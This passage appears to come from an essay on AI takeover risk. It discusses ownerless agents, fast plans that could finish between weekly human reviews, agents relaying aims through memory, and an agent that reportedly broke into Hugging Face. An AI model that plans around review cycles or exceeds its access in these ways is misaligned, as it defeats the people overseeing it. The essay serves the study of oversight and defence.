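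An ownerless agent would also have to pay its own running costs. At £2 an hour, which is what the invoice agent costs, a month of continuous running would come to about £1,440. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop, hasn't made a profit even with human help, so earning enough seems a real obstacle for now. However, a person who had deliberately released an agent could pay its costs, and cheaper computing would make it easier for the agent to pay them itself.

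Demand still matters indirectly, because an ownerless agent would need abilities that somebody had trained. If working for months requires special training that no customer will fund, most ownerless agents would fail fairly soon. But if the ability carries over from shorter jobs, they would have it even without that funding.

### Plans that fit between two reviews

A sufficiently capable AI might not need months to take over. Between one Friday review and the next, a thousand agents as fast as the coding agent could do almost 300 working years of human labour. They couldn't put all of that into one plan, because some steps have to wait for others, and building factories or winning people's trust takes time however fast an AI thinks. But a plan that needed mostly computer work could be finished before the next review. OpenAI took days to realise that one of its agents had broken into Hugging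 Face, and that agent was much less capable than the AIs in most takeover scenarios.

Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover assume an AI so powerful that it could succeed easily, in many different ways. He finds this "disturbingly plausible" if AI capabilities grow extremely fast, but far from certain, because other powerful AIs would already exist and could help restrain it. Weekly reviews would do little against such an AI, but they would be more useful against a weaker one, which would need longer to carry out its plan and would therefore face more reviews.

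### What a limit on demand would change

If companies only want agents that can work from one review to the next, the risk from a lone agent falls more than other takeover risks. Companies would have no reason to pay for training over months or to give one agent authority for that long. The risk would fall less if agents became able to work for months as a by-product of training for shorter jobs, because a single laboratory, intelligence service or hobbyist could then use that ability.

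Short cycles would also reduce the risk of a relay if reviewers inspected what agents remember and tell each other, and could recognise a harmful aim. Weekly reviews would make little difference if managers looked only at finished work or approved it without reading it. Smaller assignments would help too. Redwood points out that an AI that cares only about its current task has less scope for ambitious misbehaviour when the task is one small research problem than when it is to advance AI in general.

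Limited demand for agents that work alone for months would also do little about fast plans or agents that already had no owner, but it might still help people defend themselves. Barak and Edelman expect AIs with short-term goals to do most of the work, and Carlsmith notes that finding weaknesses in software or judging whether an action looks suspicious doesn't seem to require especially long-term goals. Companies could therefore have plenty of capable AIs for defense without ever buying a months-long agent.

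Carlsmith is more hopeful about avoiding a single all-powerful AI than about avoiding dependence on many AIs that could together disempower people. A business that reviewed all 10,000 of its agents every Friday could still depend on them in this way if it had no other means of checking or replacing their work.
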